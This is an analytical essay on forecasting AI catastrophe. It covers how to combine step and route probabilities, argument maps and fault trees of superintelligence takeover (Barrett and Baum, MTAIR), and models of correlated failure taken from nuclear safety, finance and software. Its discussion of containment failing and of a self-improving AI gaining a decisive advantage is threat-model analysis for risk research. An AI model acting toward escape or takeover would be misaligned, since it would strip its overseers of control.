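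The comparison is harder when steps share causes. If the seven steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would have a 90% chance of success, and the person who said 70% would be too pessimistic. An intuition that is wrong about marbles can therefore be nearly right about steps that depend on the same thing.

Yudkowsky's claim that people give middling probabilities to every stage has some experimental support. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. Each person gave either a low value they were 90% sure the truth exceeded, or a high value they were 90% sure it didn't reach. They were wrong 24% of the time instead of 10%, so they were too confident. A second group saw the first group's typical values and judged the odds that each was too high or too low. Events this group gave an average probability of 34%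 happened only 26% of the time, so they were too cautious.

Someone who made the second group's mistake would give a 66% probability to steps that happen 74% of the time. For a chain of six independent steps, they would estimate an 8% chance that all six happen, when the correct answer is 16%.

But people asked for odds can also be too confident. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which 66 people picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. Someone who made that mistake at six independent steps would calculate a 94% chance for a chain whose true chance was 15%. The product of several estimates can therefore be much too high or much too low, depending on how the forecaster made them. Yudkowsky's warning applies to people who hedge at every step, and the experiments don't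 show that everybody does.

A list of routes can correct an estimate or inflate it, depending on what the forecaster had already considered. Some of the Stanford doctors may have forgotten about appendicitis until they saw it, and if so they were right to give the unlisted diagnoses more weight. The Tel Aviv physicians surely knew that heart patients can live for more than ten years, so naming that outcome only drew their attention to it. A forecaster can separate the two effects by writing down an overall probability before reading a list of routes, then marking which routes are new to them. Routes they had already considered give little reason to raise the estimate.

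### Events that have never happened

People can underestimate or overestimate an unprecedented danger. Slovic and colleagues cite research finding that people living on flood plains had trouble imagining floods worse than those they had experienced. They also describe how biologists warned in the 1970s about hypothetical dangers from recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Someone who has never thought about AI catastrophe may resemble the flood-plain residents, while someone who has spent years reading scenarios may be closer to the public that heard the warnings about recombinant DNA.

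People probably overlook missing branches when forecasting AI too. The mechanics had seen many cars fail to start and still overlooked most of the branches the researchers had removed, and nobody has seen an AI takeover. But the size of the correction doesn't carry over to AI, because the researchers knew which branches they had cut from the tree, whereas an AI forecaster doesn't know how many routes are missing or whether all the listed ones are possible.

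Splitting may inflate estimates more for AI than for medicine. *Support Theory* reports that the inflation is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. A doctor can ask how many of 100 similar patients survived, but AI forecasters have no group of similar superintelligences to count. The most helpful prompts in Schoenegger and colleagues' first study also asked how often similar events happen, although their advantage was significant in only one of two analyses.

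The tests with language models are the weakest guide to long AI forecasts. Their questions, on topics such as bond yields, court cases and rocket launches, resolved within about ten weeks. Errors in a forecast for 2043 have much longer to build up, and forecasters don't get quick feedback on their estimates for each step.

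## Argument maps and fault trees of AI futures

When a forecast is written as prose or a list of numbers, readers can easily miss whether a claim is a required step, an alternative route or just a reason to believe something. Some researchers have therefore drawn arguments about AI as diagrams. An argument map connects claims to the reasons for them, while a fault tree connects an event to its causes. The two look alike, but a calculation that works for one can give the wrong answer for the other.

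### Linked and convergent premises

In argumentation theory, the study of how people support claims with reasons, premises are linked if they support a conclusion only together. "This AI wants something that would kill us" and "this AI can get what it wants" are linked, because neither makes the AI much of a threat without the other. Premises are convergent if each supports the conclusion separately. "Chip makers are building more factories" and "AI companies have signed long contracts for computing power" both support the conclusion that AI will have more computers to run on, and each would still support it if the other were false.

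*CHECKWHY* (2024), a paper on checking causal claims, writes linked premises as P₁ ∧ P₂ → C and convergent ones as P₁ ∨ P₂ → C, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and C is the conclusion. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) calls two arguments linked if the strength of each depends on the presence of the other.

The test can be hard to apply. "AI companies are spending more on computers" looks like a reason by itself to expect better AI, but only because readers assume that more computing power makes AI better. Once someone states that assumption, the two premises are linked. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) notes that the distinction is often ambiguous in real texts, and that theorists still debate whether a model of arguments needs it.

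A seminar at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology mapped the central argument of Bostrom's book in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. Three theses support the conclusion that a superintelligent system would probably take over the Earth's resources and drive humanity extinct. The first is that such a system could bring any resource under its control. The second is that intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The third is that nearly any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources. These premises are linked, though the map doesn't use that word. A system that could take over might still be harmless if intelligence led to good goals, or if most goals needed few resources.

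Bostrom's many paths to superintelligence share a single box on this map. Another box contains the claim that intelligent systems can improve themselves, and both boxes support the claim that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century. The map doesn't show whether the two are linked. Self-improvement needs a system to start from, so it depends on at least one path working. The paths depend less on self-improvement, since people might build a superintelligence without it, though later.

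An "or" can also appear inside a linked argument. Bostrom holds that people can control a superintelligence either by containing it or by choosing its goals, and that containment is unreliable. He concludes that they have to choose its goals well. The first premise offers two options, but the argument needs both premises, so it fails if containment is reliable.

The map also shows where one claim supports several arguments. The claim that superintelligence is an existential risk supports two arguments for slowing research, one about machines and the other about enhancing human intelligence. It also supports two arguments against slowing down, which are that research on machines would prompt society to prepare and that smarter people could better solve the control problem. Rejecting the claim therefore undermines arguments on both sides.

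### Separate reasons and separate routes

The "or" in the notation for convergent premises can be mistaken for the "or" between independent routes to an outcome. Suppose two analysts each put 60% on AGI arriving by 2035. Treating their opinions as independent routes would give a probability of 1 − 0.4², or 84%. But the formula for routes doesn't apply, because the analysts' opinions don't cause AGI to arrive.

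The right answer depends on the analysts' starting probabilities and evidence. If they relied on exactly the same evidence, the second opinion adds nothing and the answer is 60%. If they both started at 50% and found independent evidence, the combined probability is 69%. If they both started at 80% and each found independent evidence against AGI by 2035, it is 36%. In that last case, the starting odds are 4 to 1 and each analyst's evidence multiplies them by 0.375, which leaves odds of about 0.56 to 1. Combining evidence can therefore give a probability lower than either analyst's estimate, whereas adding a second route to an event can never make it less likely.

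The same confusion can inflate forecasts of catastrophe when forecasters count ten arguments that alignment is hard as ten separate ways for AI to kill everyone. The arguments are reasons to raise a single probability, and if they all rest on the same intuition about how minds work, together they may justify raising it little more than one of them would.

Linked premises also differ from required steps. An outcome can't happen if a required step fails, but a conclusion may still be true if a linked premise is false and the argument fails. Suppose one of the three premises on the Karlsruhe map is false because intelligence does tend to bring good goals with it. A superintelligence controlled by terrorists could still cause extinction. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises, each given the ones before, therefore gives only a lower limit on the probability of the conclusion, and it gives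 that limit only if the premises together guarantee the conclusion.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

A fault tree avoids this ambiguity because its boxes contain events and conditions rather than reasons. Barrett and Baum (2017) drew one in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* for the scenario in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, gains a decisive advantage over humanity and causes a global catastrophe.

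Six conditions, joined by AND, must all hold. It must be possible for a self-improving AI to become superintelligent, someone must build a "seed AI" that can start the process, and containment must fail. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe goals.

The first two conditions overlap. Barrett and Baum define a seed AI as one capable of becoming superintelligent, so building one would show that superintelligence is possible. Suppose there is a 70% chance that superintelligence is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that someone builds a seed AI. The chance of a seed AI is then 35%. A forecaster who multiplies that 35% by 70% again will get 24.5%, because they have counted the same doubt twice.

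Below the second condition, the tree branches into kinds of seed AI, joined by OR. One branch covers AI that isn't a full copy of a brain: a general intelligence at about the human level, a specialist in AI research that is worse than humans at most other things, a partial imitation of the brain, or some other new design. Whole brain emulation has its own branch, with its three steps joined by AND, and a final branch covers any other seed AI. The tree contains several catch-all entries, the kind that people in the fault-tree experiment underestimated.

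Barrett and Baum's account of containment shows how easy it is to choose the wrong gate. They write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail or if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence. They then restate this as an AI becoming superintelligent *and* nobody containing it. The restatement must be right, because either safeguard alone would be enough to stop the AI. If each safeguard has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 25% with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate.

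In other places they don't know which gate is right, so they draw one labelled "AND/OR?". They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and a catch-all for anything else. Any one might be enough, or the AI might need all four. Developers could also take measures while the AI is improving itself, and these might be an alternative to the earlier measures or needed as well.

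Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in the tree because they thought estimating them rigorously would take far more research. But even someone with the probabilities would still need to know the gates. The table assumes a 50% chance of failure for each of the four measures, and also for the measures taken during self-improvement, with all the failures independent.

| Measures before launch | Measures during self-improvement | Chance of failing to make the goals safe |
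|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four is enough | An alternative to those before launch | 3% |
| All four are needed | An alternative to those before launch | 47% |
| Any one of the four is enough | Needed as well | 53% |
| All four are needed | Needed as well | 97% |

Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates its own probability. If all four combinations are equally likely, the overall chance of failure is 50%. That average is correct, but it doesn't show which combination is right, which is what the forecaster most needs to find out. Soares's disagreement with Cappelen and colleagues is also partly about gates, so better estimates for the individual items on their lists wouldn't settle what survival requires.

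The tree also includes decisions that could lower the risk, such as setting up boards to review dangerous research. Arrows run from these boards to every kind of seed AI. If the boards are weak, all the routes become more likely at once, so a forecaster using the tree shouldn't treat its branches as independent. Because the tree covers only self-improving AI that takes control from humanity, any probability calculated from it is a lower limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind.

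### MTAIR and the earliest date

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project began publishing a much larger diagram in 2021. The diagram extends Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 map of the main disagreements about AI alignment. Its boxes stand for disputed claims and uncertain quantities, some joined by AND, OR or NOT. An arrow from one box to another means that learning about the first should change the forecast for the second, even if the first doesn't cause the second. The final outputs are the chances of various kinds of catastrophe.

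The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes software that can accept probabilities and other numbers as inputs. But in 2021 the project was still mostly planning to ask experts for those numbers, so MTAIR is better evidence of how the arguments fit together than of how likely any outcome is.

One part of the model estimates when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically important information processing that people do. It considers several approaches, including present-day deep learning with ordinary improvements, simulated evolution, hybrids of deep learning and hand-written symbolic rules, and methods based on cognitive science. Each approach generally needs enough hardware and the right software, so it succeeds when the later of the two arrives. High-level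 machine intelligence arrives when the first approach succeeds.

The approaches share many inputs. They all use the same forecast of how much computing power a project could afford, which is the project's budget divided by the price of computation. Simulated evolution and deep learning also both depend on how rarely an environment or a set of training data leads to general intelligence. If very few do, both approaches are less likely to succeed.

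The modellers warn that choosing the earliest date among several approaches can make the forecast too early. Each estimated date contains some error, and the approach that looks earliest is likely to be one whose date was underestimated. Forecasters call this the optimiser's curse. Choosing the latest date among several requirements can make the forecast too late for the same reason. The modellers didn't know which bias was larger, so they corrected for neither.

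These biases can be large. Suppose five routes would all succeed in 2050, but a forecaster's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8 years. The mean of the five estimates is unbiased, but the earliest is on average about 9 years too soon, which puts the forecast in 2041. With two routes, the earliest estimate is about 4.5 years too soon, and with ten it is about 12.

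A single route might instead need both hardware and software. If both would be ready in 2050 and the forecaster makes the same kind of error about each, the later of the two estimates is on average about 4.5 years too late. With five routes that each have two such requirements, the final forecast is about 3 years too early. With three requirements per route, the two biases almost exactly cancel.

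These figures hold only if the errors are independent and the true dates are the same. If half the variance in the errors comes from mistakes that affect all five estimates, such as one about chip prices, the bias with one requirement per route falls from about 9 years to between 6 and 7. If all the errors are identical, choosing the earliest date adds no bias, although the forecast may still be badly wrong. The bias is also small when one route's true date is decades before the others, because the forecaster will nearly always pick that route.

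The 8 years could also describe luck rather than the forecaster's error. In the example, the true dates are fixed and the forecaster is mistaken about them. Suppose instead that the forecaster is right that each route will take until 2050 on average, but luck could make any of them 8 years faster or slower. If the routes' luck is independent, the earliest one will tend to succeed around 2041, and the forecaster should predict that date. Many real estimates mix luck with error, and moving the date later to correct for the error is a mistake if most of the spread is luck.

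The diagram has no loops, so it can't fully represent developments that feed on themselves. The authors note that AI could raise economic output before it reaches the human level, which could pay for more AI, and that spending on hardware can lower its price. The model lets early AI systems speed up the development of better algorithms, but only as a one-way adjustment. That was a reasonable simplification in 2021, but it is a more serious omission now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

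### Conditional trees

A full model needs hundreds of estimates, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller method based on interviews. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change their estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

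For each event, a forecaster estimates how likely it is, and how likely extinction is if it happens and if it doesn't. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance might think that a warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise the risk to 11%. Its absence should then lower the risk to 1%, because 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. If the forecaster says that the warning sign would raise the risk but its absence wouldn't lower it, their probabilities are inconsistent.

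The researchers scored questions by how much eight superforecasters expected the answers to change their minds. A question about a dramatic event scores low if the event is very unlikely to happen. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the researchers' questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

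The superforecasters estimated that the method's best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectively, would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular platform questions.

A conditional tree can include events that are neither steps nor routes. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. On average, the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if this happened. A commenter on the Institute's forum summary found that surprising, because such a scare might make governments take the danger seriously. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event. They added that in another study, the worried participants said that warnings in which AI killed many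 people or did great damage would *lower* their estimates of doom.

Both answers could be reasonable, because a disaster can be evidence that AI is dangerous and can also cause people to make it safer. The overall effect depends on the disaster. A single arrow in a diagram can show the overall effect but not the reasons for it. To show those, a forecaster needs separate boxes for how dangerous AI is and how people respond, which brings the model closer to MTAIR's size.

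### Extracting models from texts

The MTAIR team built its model by hand from a large literature. Meyer's master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), introduces AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to do much of this work. It first turns a text into a hierarchy of claims, then adds probabilities to make a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain events in which each event has a probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. Meyer tested the system on Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, among other texts, and reports that it reduced weeks of work to minutes.

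As a check, two people also extracted models by hand from Carlsmith's report and another paper. They largely agreed on the structure but differed on the probabilities. This suggests that readers can agree on what depends on what in a carefully organised argument. It is weaker evidence about the looser essays that make up much of the debate, and Meyer describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary.

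Gates may be harder for software to extract than claims. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) describes another system that maps arguments, and two annotators generally approved of how it sorted premises into linked and convergent. They agreed with each other less about this (a score of 0.80) than about whether it had found the unstated premises (0.95) or the attacks on an inference (0.88). A few sorting mistakes would do little harm in a map for readers, but in a model that calculates probabilities, a single wrong gate could affect the result more than any of the input numbers.

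### Pathways from AI to harm

Other researchers work forwards from a dangerous capability to the harm it might do. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws a flowchart for each of six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control. The flowcharts show where people could intervene. For example, they could limit the harm from data centres' energy use by improving efficiency, supplying clean power or removing carbon afterwards. But each chart follows only one example scenario and has no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the risk is overall.

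In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do add numbers. For cyberattacks, they estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They ask experts for a range for each quantity, then repeatedly draw random values from those ranges to get a range for the total damage.

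If all four estimates are 50% too high, the estimate of total damage is about five times too high. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that most current models assume independence, rarely with a stated justification. Modeling the correlations is laborious, since five quantities have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten quantities have 45. The 22 experts at their workshop also reached no consensus on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or something else best suits each kind of AI risk.

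### Evidence that mapping helps

There is little evidence yet that any of these diagrams makes forecasts more accurate. McCaslin and colleagues measured how much people expected to change their minds, not whether the change would bring them closer to the truth. Many of the forecasts were also very quick judgments about remote possibilities. The researchers suggest checking whether forecasters change their minds as they expected when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. That check would test the forecasters' consistency more than their accuracy about 2100.

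Models of nearer harms should be easier to check. If one predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and the damage doesn't rise, its makers can find out within a year or two that something is wrong. But Murray and colleagues say there is still little data on harm that can be traced to AI. The closest thing to a direct test of accuracy is still a study without a map, in which Bosse and colleagues found a small gain when a language model saw forecasts for related subquestions.

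There is better evidence that breaking an argument up helps people find where they disagree. Kaufman's cryonics exercise and the exchange between Carlsmith and Soares both helped in this way. But finding a disagreement doesn't necessarily narrow it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Neither side moved much towards the other during the study.

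## How to model routes that fail together

A forecaster can model whatever links the routes, which takes much less work than estimating a correlation for every pair. Three simple models do this, and each needs only one or two numbers beyond the chances of the individual routes.

### Favourable and unfavourable worlds

In the shared-state model, the world is either favourable or unfavourable to every route, and the forecaster doesn't know which. The state can be a fact about nature, such as whether current learning methods could ever produce general intelligence. It can also be a fact about people, such as Trump's strength as a candidate or the competence that, in Soares's view, links the problems on his list.

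Let w be the probability that the world is favourable, a the chance that a route works in a favourable world, and b its chance in an unfavourable one. Within each world the routes are independent, so for n routes:

P(at least one works) = w × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] + (1 − w) × [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ]

If five routes each have a 55% chance of working in a favourable world and a 5% chance in an unfavourable one, and the two worlds are equally likely, each route has a 30% chance overall. The chance that at least one route works is 98% in the favourable world and 23% in the unfavourable one, which averages to 60%. A forecaster who assumed the routes were independent would calculate 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

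The chance that all five work rises instead, from 0.24% (0.3⁵) under independence to 2.5%, almost all of it from the favourable world. If the five events were required steps rather than routes, a forecaster who multiplied five 30% chances would underestimate the chance of success by a factor of about ten.

Extra routes also help less than they would if the routes were independent. Going from five routes to ten raises the chance of at least one success from 60% to 70%, whereas ten independent routes would have a 97% chance. In a favourable world, at least one of the first five routes is already nearly certain to succeed, so most of the gain has to come from the unfavourable world, where each new route has only a 5% chance.

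The size of the effect depends on how different the two worlds are. In every row of this table the worlds are equally likely and each route has a 30% chance overall.

| Chance per route in the two worlds | At least one of five works | All five work | Next route's chance after three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 83% | 0.24% | 30% |
| 45% and 15% | 75% | 0.93% | 21% |
| 55% and 5% | 60% | 2.5% | 10% |
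| 60% and 0% | 49% | 3.9% | 4% |

The estimate that assumes the routes are independent stays close when the worlds differ moderately, but it is far off when they differ greatly. In the bottom row, the chance of success cannot rise above 50%, however many routes there are.

Using only two worlds is a simplification. A forecaster can add more worlds, or give each route its own chance of success in each world, provided that each route's average chance across the worlds still matches what the forecaster believes about it. A harder problem is that routes may still be linked within a world. Two projects that need the same scarce chip, for example, aren't independent even in a world that is generally favourable to AI.

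### Updating on failed routes

The last column of the table comes from Bayes' rule. In the example with chances of 55% and 5%, three routes in a row fail 0.45³, or 9.1%, of the time in the favourable world and 0.95³, or 85.7%, of the time in the unfavourable one. The two worlds started out equally likely, so after three failures the chance that the world is favourable is 9.1 / (9.1 + 85.7), or 9.6%. The next route's chance is then

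0.096 × 55% + 0.904 × 5% ≈ 10%

The decline is steepest at the start. One failure lowers the next route's chance from 30% to 21%, a second lowers it to 14%, and a third to 10%. After three failures, the chance that at least one of the remaining two routes works is 16%. Under independence, it would still be 51%. If the first route works, the second's chance rises from 30% to 51%.

How much to update depends on why the route failed. If a company drops a promising method because its investors leave, that is little evidence about whether related methods would work. A route that is late hasn't failed yet, although a long delay is some evidence against it. The failure of a route that was unlikely to work is weaker evidence than the failure of a promising one. Suppose each of the three failed routes had only a 10% chance of working in the favourable world and a 1% chance in the unfavourable one.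 Their failure would lower the chance that the world is favourable only from 50% to 43%.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear reactors have several copies of important parts such as pumps, and safety engineers need to know how likely it is that all the copies fail at once. The beta-factor model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a common cause that strikes every copy. If Q is the chance that a component fails, and β is the fraction of its failures that have a common cause:

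Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

When any one of n components is enough, the chance that they all fail is approximately

P(all fail) ≈ [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ + βQ

The table uses a 1% chance of failure for each component and a β of 2%.

| Components | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a β of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.030% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.020% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.020% |

The first backup makes total failure about 34 times less likely. The second lowers the remaining risk by only a third, and the third hardly changes it. The risk can't fall below βQ, which is 0.02% here, however many backups the engineers add. They can get below that only by making the components more reliable or removing the common causes.

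The 2% comes from *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), which analysed common-cause failures (CCFs) at US nuclear plants. For a typical pair of components, a shared cause disabled both in about 2% of failures. Suppose each component fails once in 1,000 attempts to use it. If failures were independent, its partner would fail alongside it only 0.1% of the time, so 2% is 20 times higher. The highest figure, about 15%, was for the moving screens that keep debris out of a plant's water intakes, when extreme conditions clogged them. Debris that clogs one screen is likely to reach the one beside it.

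The same data show a weakness in the model, which assumes that every common cause disables the whole group. Ma and Kvarfordt estimate that a common cause disables every component in only about 0.5% of failures in groups of three and 0.25% in groups of four. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reports that from 1995 to 2005, common causes completely disabled both components in 25 of 80 events involving pairs, but all four components in only 2 of 59 events involving groups of four.

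The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore prefers a more detailed version called the alpha-factor model, which has separate fractions for causes that disable exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. If each of three components has a 1% chance of failing, Ma and Kvarfordt's fractions give a chance of about 0.005% that all three fail. This is a quarter of the beta-factor model's estimate, but 50 times what it would be if the failures were independent. The NRC's handbook for risk analysts says the simpler model can still be useful when there is little information about common causes.

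The beta-factor model needs little information, which is usually all AI forecasters have, but it is better suited to components that rarely fail than to research that often does. Suppose five research routes each have a 70% chance of failing, and β is 2%. The formula puts the chance that they all fail at 16.6%, which is lower than the 16.8% under independence. A common cause of failure can't have that effect. The formula is wrong here because it ignores the overlap between independent and common-cause failures, which is negligible when failures are rare but not at 70%. An exact calculation gives 17.5%.

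The corrected arithmetic still doesn't give a forecaster the right β. To match the shared-state example, in which all five routes fail 40% of the time, β would have to be about 53%, and a forecaster couldn't use the reactor data to choose between 2% and 53% for AI research. The exact version is also just a shared-state model in which no route can work in the unfavourable world. That assumption suits a flood that disables every pump, but an unfavourable fact about AI would more often make several routes harder without making any of them impossible.

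The NRC's advice on updating also applies to AI. After a component fails, NRC analysts raise the estimated chance that the same cause would disable the backups, because leaving it unchanged would always understate the risk. In the example with a β of 2%, one component's failure raises the other's chance of failing from 1% to about 3%.

### The one-factor Gaussian copula

A copula is a way of joining separate probabilities into a model of how events happen together. The one-factor Gaussian copula gives each route a score:

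Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

Here M is a hidden variable that all the routes share, and Zᵢ is luck that affects only route i. Both follow the standard normal distribution, or bell curve. A route works if its score is above a cut-off c, which the forecaster sets to match the route's overall chance of success. For a route with a 30% chance, c is 0.52. The correlation between any two scores is ρ. If ρ is 0%, the routes are independent, and if it is 100%, routes with equal chances all succeed or all fail.

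Instead of two worlds, this model has a continuous range of them, from very bad values of M to very good ones. Once M has a particular value m, the routes are independent, and each works with probability

p(m) = Φ[(√ρ × m − c) / √(1 − ρ)]

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The forecaster uses this to calculate the chance that every route fails for each value of M, averages the results, and subtracts the average from 1.

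With five routes at 30% each and a ρ of 50%, the copula gives a 63% chance that at least one works and a 5.5% chance that all five do. The two-world example gave 60% and 2.5%. The chance that any given pair of routes both succeed is about 16% in the copula and 15% in the two-world model. The two models therefore give nearly the same probabilities for each route and each pair, but the copula makes five successes about twice as likely. Even a forecaster who knew the correlation of every pair would have to make an assumption about larger groups.

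That assumption was very important in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled thousands of loans together and sold the income from them in slices. Buyers of the safest slices lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted together, so the value of those slices depended on joint extremes. The Stanford finance professor Darrell Duffie said the market for bundles of corporate debt relied "almost exclusively" on copula-based correlation models (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The Gaussian copula and financial risk correlation*, 2009). Banks and rating agencies also used Gaussian copulas for mortgage securities, and Donnelly and Embrechts single out the model's drawbacks in discussing the crisis in *The Devil Is in the Tails* (2010).

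A Gaussian copula weakens the link between two events as they become rarer. If two securities have a ρ of 50% and each has a 10% chance of failing, the failure of one raises the other's chance of failing to 32%. If each has a 1% chance, it raises the other's to 13%, and if each has a 0.1% chance, to only about 5%. For any ρ below 100%, this figure falls towards zero as the events become rarer.

A nationwide fall in house prices can link rare failures much more tightly than that. If such a fall accounted for half of each security's 0.1% chance of failing, and always ruined both, then when one failed, there would be at least a 50% chance that the other had too. The two would fail together about nine times as often as the copula predicts. People who set ρ using years when house prices were rising would have made the problem worse, because they would have seen few joint defaults. The formula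 was only partly at fault, since a higher ρ would have given a higher chance of joint failure.

When AI research routes each have a middling chance of success, the copula and the shared-state model give similar chances that at least one works (63% and 60%). The choice of model matters much more for safeguards against catastrophe, each of which might have a very small chance of failing. A forecaster who models these safeguards using a Gaussian copula with a moderate ρ could greatly underestimate the chance that they fail together.

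### Programs written separately

Many reactor components are near copies of one another, which may be why they fail together. Different approaches to a research problem should have less in common. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether people who work separately also fail independently. Engineers had hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. This works best if different teams make different mistakes.

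Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the project with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran them all on a million more. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests.

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

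Redundancy still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while a pair failed together on 13, so when one program failed, another was usually right. But if failures had been independent, an average pair would have failed together on only 0.4 tests in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated how often pairs fail together by a factor of more than 30.

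About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Some parts were apparently difficult for everyone, so the tests that depended on them acted like an unfavourable world.

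The experiment used student programmers and one fairly small problem, and Knight and Leveson accept that the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that separate work doesn't guarantee independence. A later study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, notes that independence is a reasonable assumption for parts that physically wear out, but not automatically for design faults. AI research routes are more like designs than like parts that wear out, so their independence can't simply be assumed either.

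Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that when software has to be extremely reliable, nobody can show by experiment that failures are independent, because they are too rare to observe in any practical test. They also consider the theoretical arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it. Anyone who claimed that several AI safeguards together had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing would face the same problem.

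The question has become practical again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. If the same model writes every version, the versions may well share more faults than the 27 students' programs did.

### Estimating dependence without a failure record

AI forecasters have no failure record, and even the nuclear industry has few recent failures to count. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 164 common-cause events at US reactors from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety but makes the estimates harder to update. The Electric Power Research Institute (2026) warns that many estimates for particular kinds of cause now depend mainly on the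 analysts' starting assumptions.

Forecasters can look for common causes of failure by asking what single fact would defeat several routes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) takes this approach to AI safety, checking seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail.

For example, nearly all of Forethought's four routes to better sample efficiency would be less likely to work if Reed is right that an AI in a data centre lacks the contact it needs with the real economy. A forecaster might think there is a 40% chance that Reed is right, and give each route a 5% chance of working if so and a 50% chance if not. Each route then has a 32% chance overall, and the chance that at least one works is 64%. Treating the routes as independent would give 79%.

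The forecaster can check these guesses by imagining that three of the routes have failed and estimating the last one's chance of success. The model gives 13%. If 25% seems more sensible, the forecaster has either made the two worlds too different or given Reed's claim too much weight. People can think about this question concretely, whereas few could say whether ρ should be 30% or 50%.

Engineers' experience suggests where to look for common causes. The NRC's handbook mentions shared operating conditions, surroundings, designs or manufacturers, and maintenance. Research routes might similarly share chips, a source of money, a theory or a way of measuring success. Ma and Zhang's paper reports that failures due to a component's surroundings are two to three times as likely to be shared as failures in general, while those that start inside the component are about half as likely. If AI research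 is similar, a forecaster should worry more about a shortage of chips or a change in the law than about technical problems specific to one method.

Routes that look different can fail together because they share a small part. Some reactors have both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, so that a problem with one kind of engine won't stop them all. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing that seals the pumps failed in both kinds of pump. Similarly, two very different ways of training an AI might depend on the same flawed safety test.

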